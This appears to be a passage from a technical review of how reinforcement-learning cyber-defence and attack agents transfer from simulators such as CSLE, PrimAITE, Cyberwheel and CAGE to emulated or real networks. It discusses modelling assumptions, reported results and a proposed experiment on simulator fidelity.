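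For the stop-or-continue task described earlier, *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* reports that the researchers collected 21,000 samples of the 30-second alert and login counts from the twin, equivalent to about a week of continuous measurement. The simulation draws its readings from the measured distributions. Readings during an intrusion overlap with readings when there is none, so the agent must act on ambiguous evidence, as it would on the twin.

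The model assumes that successive readings are independent, given whether an intrusion is under way, but real alerts often come in bursts. Suppose a reading is three times as likely during an intrusion, and a single harmless fault produces that reading four times in a row. The model multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 3⁴ = 81, when the evidence justifies a factor closer to 3. A defender who started with a 1 per cent chance of intrusion would then estimate it at 45 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

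*CSLE* reports that the method narrows the gap between simulated and practical performance across four tasks. The tests have mainly covered ordinary IT systems. More measurements would make the simulation match the digital twin more closely, but they would not show how the twin differs from an organisation's actual network, users and attackers.

#### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

The British programme that produced PrimAITE and Yawning Titan made the most direct reported attempt to move a defender onto realistic equipment. One of its aims was to train an agent in PrimAITE and run it on PalisAIDE, which combines virtual machines with physical hardware.

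Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO symposium paper by Short that reports some success in transferring an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to a real system, though differences between the two required a great deal of engineering work. Their summary gives no scores and doesn't specify the agent's actions and observations or the individual engineering problems. This is encouraging evidence that such a transfer is possible, but the summary doesn't show how much performance the agent lost or whether PrimAITE's extra detail helped.

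#### Crossing between simulators

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested whether attacking agents can move between simulators without retraining. They trained an agent in Cyberwheel to pick a host and take the next stage of the attack there. This simple action was shared across simulators, and a translator turned it into the command each one used. The observation recorded each host's stage in the attack, whether the attacker could reach it, whether the attacker was on it and whether it was the target.

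They also trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. They trained a second network to identify which simulator an observation came from, and trained the encoder to prevent correct identification. This training needs only observations from random play in each simulator.

The first target was NetSecGame, a simulator fairly similar to Cyberwheel. The agent had 25 steps to win.

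| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 0.2% |
| Matching only the length of inputs and outputs | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Shared actions and observations | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Shared actions and observations, plus encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The shared design helped, although the agent still won less than half as often as in its original simulator. Saika and colleagues credit the encoder with reducing the drop between simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, but the encoder did this by making the agent worse in Cyberwheel and did not improve its results in NetSecGame.

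The measured benefit of the encoder was much larger in CyberBattleSim, where the agent had to take over eight machines. The agent won all 20 test episodes with the encoder and none without it. But this doesn't show how well properly matched observations would have worked without an encoder, because the version tested without one received observations of the right length whose entries had different meanings from those in training. That version took over no machines, fewer than random play did.

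For NASim's emulator, Saika and colleagues compared only how often agents used each of five types of action. The transferred agents' mixes of actions were closer than the original agent's to the mix of an agent run on the emulator (distances of 0.085 and 0.087, compared with 0.111, where 0 means identical). Agents with the same mix can still differ greatly in success, because they may use the actions in a different order or on different machines. Saika and colleagues leave full emulator tests for future work and expect problems with software versions, delayed results and unpredictable services.

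### Do more detailed environments transfer better?

None of these projects shows whether more detail improves transfer, because none trained comparable agents at different levels of detail and then tested them on the same real or emulated network. It is a plausible assumption, but still untested by these projects. Some details clearly matter, such as stolen passwords that still work after a rebuild, but adding others, such as file names or operating-system versions, may not help.

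The best evidence of transfer for defenders comes from a fairly simple model that Le and Stadler based on packet counts from a small industrial network. Their defender still did well on the emulated network, which shows that a simple model can be good enough when its few parts match measurements. Nobody tested a more detailed model, which might have done better or worse.

Abstract simulators have advantages besides speed. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues could calculate the best possible result for a line of machines with a fixed turn order and count how many of their 25 training runs reached it. Nobody knows the best achievable score for CAGE 2, so it is impossible to tell whether an agent that loses 13 points has nearly solved the task. A small simulator is also easier to check by hand.

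Adding detail to a simulator can introduce new faults. CAGE 4 made actions take different amounts of time, which is more realistic but created the problem of ignored orders. CAGE 2 could not have this problem because every action finished in one step. Hicks and colleagues are especially wary of custom simulators with a medium level of detail, which may be complicated to learn in and still fail to match a real network.

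Their advice to start small and add detail in steps therefore depends on checking the small version against high-fidelity tests. These checks matter most for what is assumed in an abstract simulator, such as whether a command really evicts an attacker, how long it takes and whether any alert appears. A defender that is optimal in Yawning Titan can be useless on a real network if the monitoring system never shows which machine is infected.

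A direct test would use three simulators with different levels of detail but the same defender commands and observations. Researchers could train five defenders in each and test all 15 on one emulated network. At one minute per step, 100 episodes of 100 steps take about a week per defender, or 104 days in total. Running eight copies of the emulated network in parallel would cut this to about two weeks. An emulator is therefore practical for comparing trained defenders, although training them in one would take years.
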